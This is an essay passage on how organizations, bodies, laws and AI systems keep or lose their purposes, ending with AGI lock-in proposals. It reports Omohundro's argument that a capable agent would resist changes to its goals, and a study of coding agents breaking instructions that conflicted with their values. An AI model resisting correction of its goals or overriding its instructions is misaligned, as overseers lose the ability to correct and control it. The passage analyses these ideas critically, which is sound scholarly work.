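Individuals might get help from software. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI "value-stewardship agents" that would keep a record of a person's values, let the person inspect and dispute it, and make plans that don't sacrifice the person's other values to a near-term goal. Such an agent might ask the couple with the Fitbits whether they really wanted to miss the opera. The proposal leaves open how to tell this help from subtle manipulation, and an agent with a simplified record of someone's values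 could itself cause value capture.

### How bodies control their parts

Bodies contain parts that could spread at the body's expense, yet most bodies hold together for a lifetime. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reviews how bodies do this. It defines "enforcement" as an action that evolved at least partly because it stops members of a cooperating group from behaving selfishly.

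Ågren and colleagues think that a shared fate, the reason biologists often give for cooperation among genes, isn't enough to explain it, because sexual reproduction lets a harmful stretch of DNA reach new lineages faster than it ruins old ones. Transposons, which copy themselves around the genome, make up about half of human DNA. But sharing a body does favour genes that suppress harmful DNA. American populations of one fruit fly evolved a way to silence a damaging transposon in less than 40 years. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one kind of transposon, and the resulting DNA is now larger than the whole genome of related species.

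Another defence is to give every competitor an equal share. Cell division normally does this by putting each of an animal's two copies of a chromosome in half of the eggs or sperm, though the *t* haplotype in mice breaks the rule. A charity could copy the rule by giving every unit the same budget whatever it does. The growth-seekers would lose their advantage, but the charity could no longer expand the units that did the most good. The ancient Athenians filled most public offices by lot, which gave ambitious men no advantage, but they elected their generals, apparently so that they could still choose the most able.

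In most animals, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, called the germ line, also separate from the rest early in life. A liver cell that multiplies uncontrollably may kill the animal, but it can't pass that trait to the animal's young. An organization could similarly keep the people who choose and train its next leaders apart from those who run its growing units. This would help an organization less than it helps a species, because a tumour can still kill the animal that has it, and an organization usually leaves no offspring. The *t* haplotype also acts inside the germ line, and anyone who wants to take over a charity with a separate appointments board can start with the board.

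Bodies also have ways to stop their own cells from harming them. Many cells with damaged DNA kill themselves before they can become cancerous. Elephants carry extra copies of a gene involved in this process, and they die of cancer less often than humans despite having far more cells. Similarly, workers in honeybee colonies stop each other from reproducing.

Imperfect policing can be enough. If the charity's growth-seeking units expand by 10% a round, head office can shrink their total by closing just over 9% of them each round. But as with the levy, the units that hide best will survive, so head office would have to keep improving its methods of finding them.

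The biological evidence for enforcement is strong, but applying it to organizations relies on analogy. The flies' defences evolved through selection among enormous numbers of flies. The charity has to devise its own defences, though it can plan ahead.

### Writing a purpose into law

Some founders try to prevent drift by setting an end date. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, required his charitable fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. John M. Olin, an American industrialist, wanted people who knew his views to spend his money, and his foundation closed in 2005.

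Legislators use a milder version called a sunset clause, under which a law or agency expires unless they renew it. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977, usually every 12 years. Such a clause would have made the polio foundation seek renewal after the vaccine. But reviewers need evidence of success, and an agency has years to prepare flattering figures. An end date also makes little sense for a lifeboat service. The evidence for end dates comes mostly from single cases, and founders who choose one may also choose unusually loyal trustees.

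Charity law can protect a purpose for longer. In England and the United States, the trustees of a charitable trust must spend its money on the stated purpose, and public officials can take them to court if they don't. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can approve a similar one under a doctrine called cy-près. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped it. Slavery was illegal by the time Massachusetts's highest court ruled on his will in 1867, so the court let the money go to people who had been enslaved.

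The law can protect the wording of a purpose better than the reason for it. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. The shares were soon worth more than $250 million. The foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court refused. The ruling preserved Buck's end if she cared mainly about Marin, but only a means to it if she cared mainly about helping the needy.

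A founder can also give a whole company to a foundation. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) studies this arrangement in Denmark, where it is common. Bosch and Rolex are examples elsewhere. The founder gives up the shares for good, so no heir can sell them and no owner can demand dividends. Nobody can dissolve the foundation while its purpose remains valid, except in bankruptcy.

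Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. One suggested reason is that a lasting owner can credibly promise things no court would enforce, such as steady jobs in return for loyalty. Such promises also make it easier to reward staff by judgment instead of a score.

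Founders may choose to give away healthy companies, so foundation ownership may not cause all of the difference. Industrial foundations also helped fund the research, though the researchers were guaranteed scientific freedom.

A larger problem is that these foundations' charters usually make preserving the company their most important goal. Michels complained that party officials had turned their organization into an end, and industrial foundations do this deliberately. The company's survival is therefore good evidence that the foundations follow their charters, but it can't show that they would protect any other purpose. A company that survived by switching from medicines to sweets would count as a success.

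A foundation-owned firm's conduct is better evidence than its survival that it still serves its founder's purpose. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* gives one researcher's account of a 28-country study they worked on, in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while staying financially competitive. But these ratings are proxies, and a firm can raise them by improving its paperwork. In Germany, foundation-owned firms employ more people than similar firms and perform slightly worse financially. They may be looking after their staff as their founders wished, or the staff may have gained influence because no owner was watching.

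A trust that supports a school for poor children controls Hershey, the American chocolate company. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company so that the school would depend less on one business. The town protested, Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale, and the trustees gave up. The law ended up protecting the company, which was the trust's means of supporting the school, even though the school was the trust's purpose.

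### Would a capable agent protect its own goals?

All these remedies rely on people who may lose interest in applying them. A sufficiently capable agent might protect its goals without outside help. In a 2008 passage that Tomasik quotes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues this using the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed the agent so that it enjoyed burning books, its future self would destroy what it now wants to save. The agent judges the change by its present goal, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change. Bostrom's argument for protecting final goals has the same structure.

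This reasoning covers only changes that an agent can foresee. The couple who cancelled dinners to count steps never faced a choice between keeping and losing their love of art. The reasoning also applies to whatever goal the agent has now. A miser who foresaw that he would stop caring about money would resist the change just as firmly. An agent that became good at protecting its goals after displacement would therefore make the displacement permanent.

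Heylighen doubts that an intelligent agent would have a single goal to protect. Living things rely on many partly inconsistent values spread throughout the body, each responding to different circumstances. He thinks an intelligent AI would need similar flexibility, and that language models already absorb a wide range of values from human writing. If he is right, protecting an agent's goals would mean preserving a balance among many values, which is much harder than guarding a single instruction.

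Tomasik shares this worry and thinks future civilization might have no overall goal, only the shifting result of many agents' goals. He adds that people can edit software much faster than evolution can change a brain, so goals may drift faster once minds are digital. Self-improvement could also corrupt an AI's goal. If an AI redesigns itself a billion times, and each redesign has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goal, the chance that the goal survives is about 37%. If the risk per redesign is one in 100 million, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. The AI could try to prove that each redesign preserves its goal, but proofs about large learned networks look extremely difficult, and each version would have to check a successor more intelligent than itself.

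Stability has an advantage over drift because values that become stable stay that way. Tomasik compares values to a golf ball that rolls around until it drops into a hole and stays there. He leans towards thinking that it is hard to make goals last, and he expects values to drift so much before they settle that the ones finally preserved may seem alien to us. He is very unsure, and the history of human institutions does not settle the question, because no human institution could copy its members or restore them to an earlier state.

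### Institutions with fixed aims

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such copying would make the difference. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work of running and defending an institution. The philosopher Will MacAskill summarizes their proposal in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one power dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution forever. It could:

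- train an AGI to understand the constitution and have its enforcement as a goal;
- give the AGI control over the army and police, or build military and police machines that obey the constitution;
- store copies of the AGI in many places;
- reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still enforce the constitution as it would.

The copies protect the text against accidents. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would last about 1,000 years on average. With three copies and a yearly repair by majority vote, the bit is lost only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which happens about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, the bit would last about 100 million years on average.

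Reloading the original AGI deals with changes of interpretation. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. But voting among copies corrects only errors that the copies don't share. If the original misunderstood the constitution, or could fall for a certain bad argument, every copy would have the same fault.

Two countries could also use such machines to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify the goals of the other's machines. The technology would then supply the free, binding agreement that is only hypothetical in the test for a coordination failure. It would also hold the parties to their agreement after their wants had changed, which goes beyond the test.

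MacAskill adds other ways values could last. Rulers might live indefinitely, people might edit their own preferences, and parents or governments might design the values of the next generation. Fewer surprises would disturb those values if no important technology remained to be invented, if one power had no rivals, or if a group that settled a star could easily defend it.

A ruler also wouldn't need all this technology at once. One who is secure for ten years can use that time to become secure for the next 20, then 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the ruler has an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10% a period, the ruler has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods and eventually loses power.

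MacAskill thinks events this century will probably have such lasting effects, and his judgment-based estimate is that they will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third. Each mechanism is plausible on its own, but nobody has yet built an AI whose understanding of a constitution could be trusted for a decade. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three current models and found that they readily broke instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, and tended to do so more as the work went on. An AGI told to enforce a constitution might similarly distort it to fit values left over from training. Reloading the original AGI would undo some of this drift, but would not remove a bias that the original already had.

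Commenters on MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better ...?*, thought that the ability to redesign minds would speed up change, and that anyone who fixed their values would lose out to those who stayed flexible. They also doubted that settlements around distant stars could keep in close enough touch to stay alike. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier work, argues that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. These objections count more against values lasting forever than against their lasting a very long time, and a bad regime that lasted only a million years would still do serious harm.

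A reply to Forethought's work in 2026 raised the subtler problem that an AI with fixed values would still learn about the world, and learning can change the concepts in which those values are expressed. An AGI told to protect "persons" would have to decide whether a copied mind was one person or two. Reloading the original AGI would give a consistent answer, but that version would never have encountered such a case. The naturalization bureau did much the same when it applied its residence rule to Bernt Balchen's time in Antarctica.

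### Keeping values or improving them

Learning that one's values were wrong can feel just like losing them. A slave owner in 1750 who foresaw that his grandchildren would be abolitionists might have seen the change only as value drift, and might have prevented it if he could have designed their values. MacAskill fears that we would lose a source of moral progress if people could design their descendants' values. He borrows the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances because older scientists die and newcomers replace them, and suggests that morality may advance the same way.

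People may even block arguments they expect to find convincing. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi in 2026, describes hypothetical decision-makers who know that hearing certain moral arguments would change how they use their resources. They might commit the resources irrevocably beforehand, or arrange never to hear the arguments. Omohundro's book-loving agent would have reason to do both.

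It would be hard to block only the bad changes to a person's values. In a reply to the forum post *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* (Marisa, 2019), one commenter distinguished changes that come from thinking hard about two conflicting values from changes caused by a head injury, propaganda or a wish for status. Most of us would want to allow the first kind and prevent the second. But someone who has adopted a fashionable opinion usually believes they thought hard about it, and the commenter suspected that most apparent cases of reflection are like this. A filter strict enough to stop every self-deception would probably also stop a good deal of honest thought.

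Another option is to delay lasting decisions. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill warns that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors we can't yet see. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger first. This is sensible, but whoever ends the danger will need a great deal of power, and lock-in escape velocity is a reason to fear that temporary arrangements will become permanent.

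Aims that people can write down exactly are also easier to preserve. An error-correcting code can keep "readmissions below 4%" intact for a hundred million years, but it can't do the same for "good care", because the meaning of those words might change even if the words survived. People who want certainty will therefore be tempted to lock in a proxy. Finnveden and his co-authors partly avoid this by proposing to store a mind that understands the aim, and the stored aim could include a procedure for revising itself. The outcome would then depend on whether that procedure is good, which the people who write it have to judge before seeing its results.

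It seems wiser to make measures easy to change and to entrench only broad ends, together with people's freedom to point out that a measure is failing them. Germany's 1949 constitution does something similar. Parliament can amend most of it with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but not the principles of human dignity and democracy. In 1957 the constitutional court upheld a law that made sex between men a crime. Parliament relaxed that law in 1969, repealed the rest in 1994 and quashed the old convictions in 2017, all without changing the article on dignity. The article would also have survived if a machine had reloaded the judges of 1957 to settle each dispute, but the men would still be criminals.
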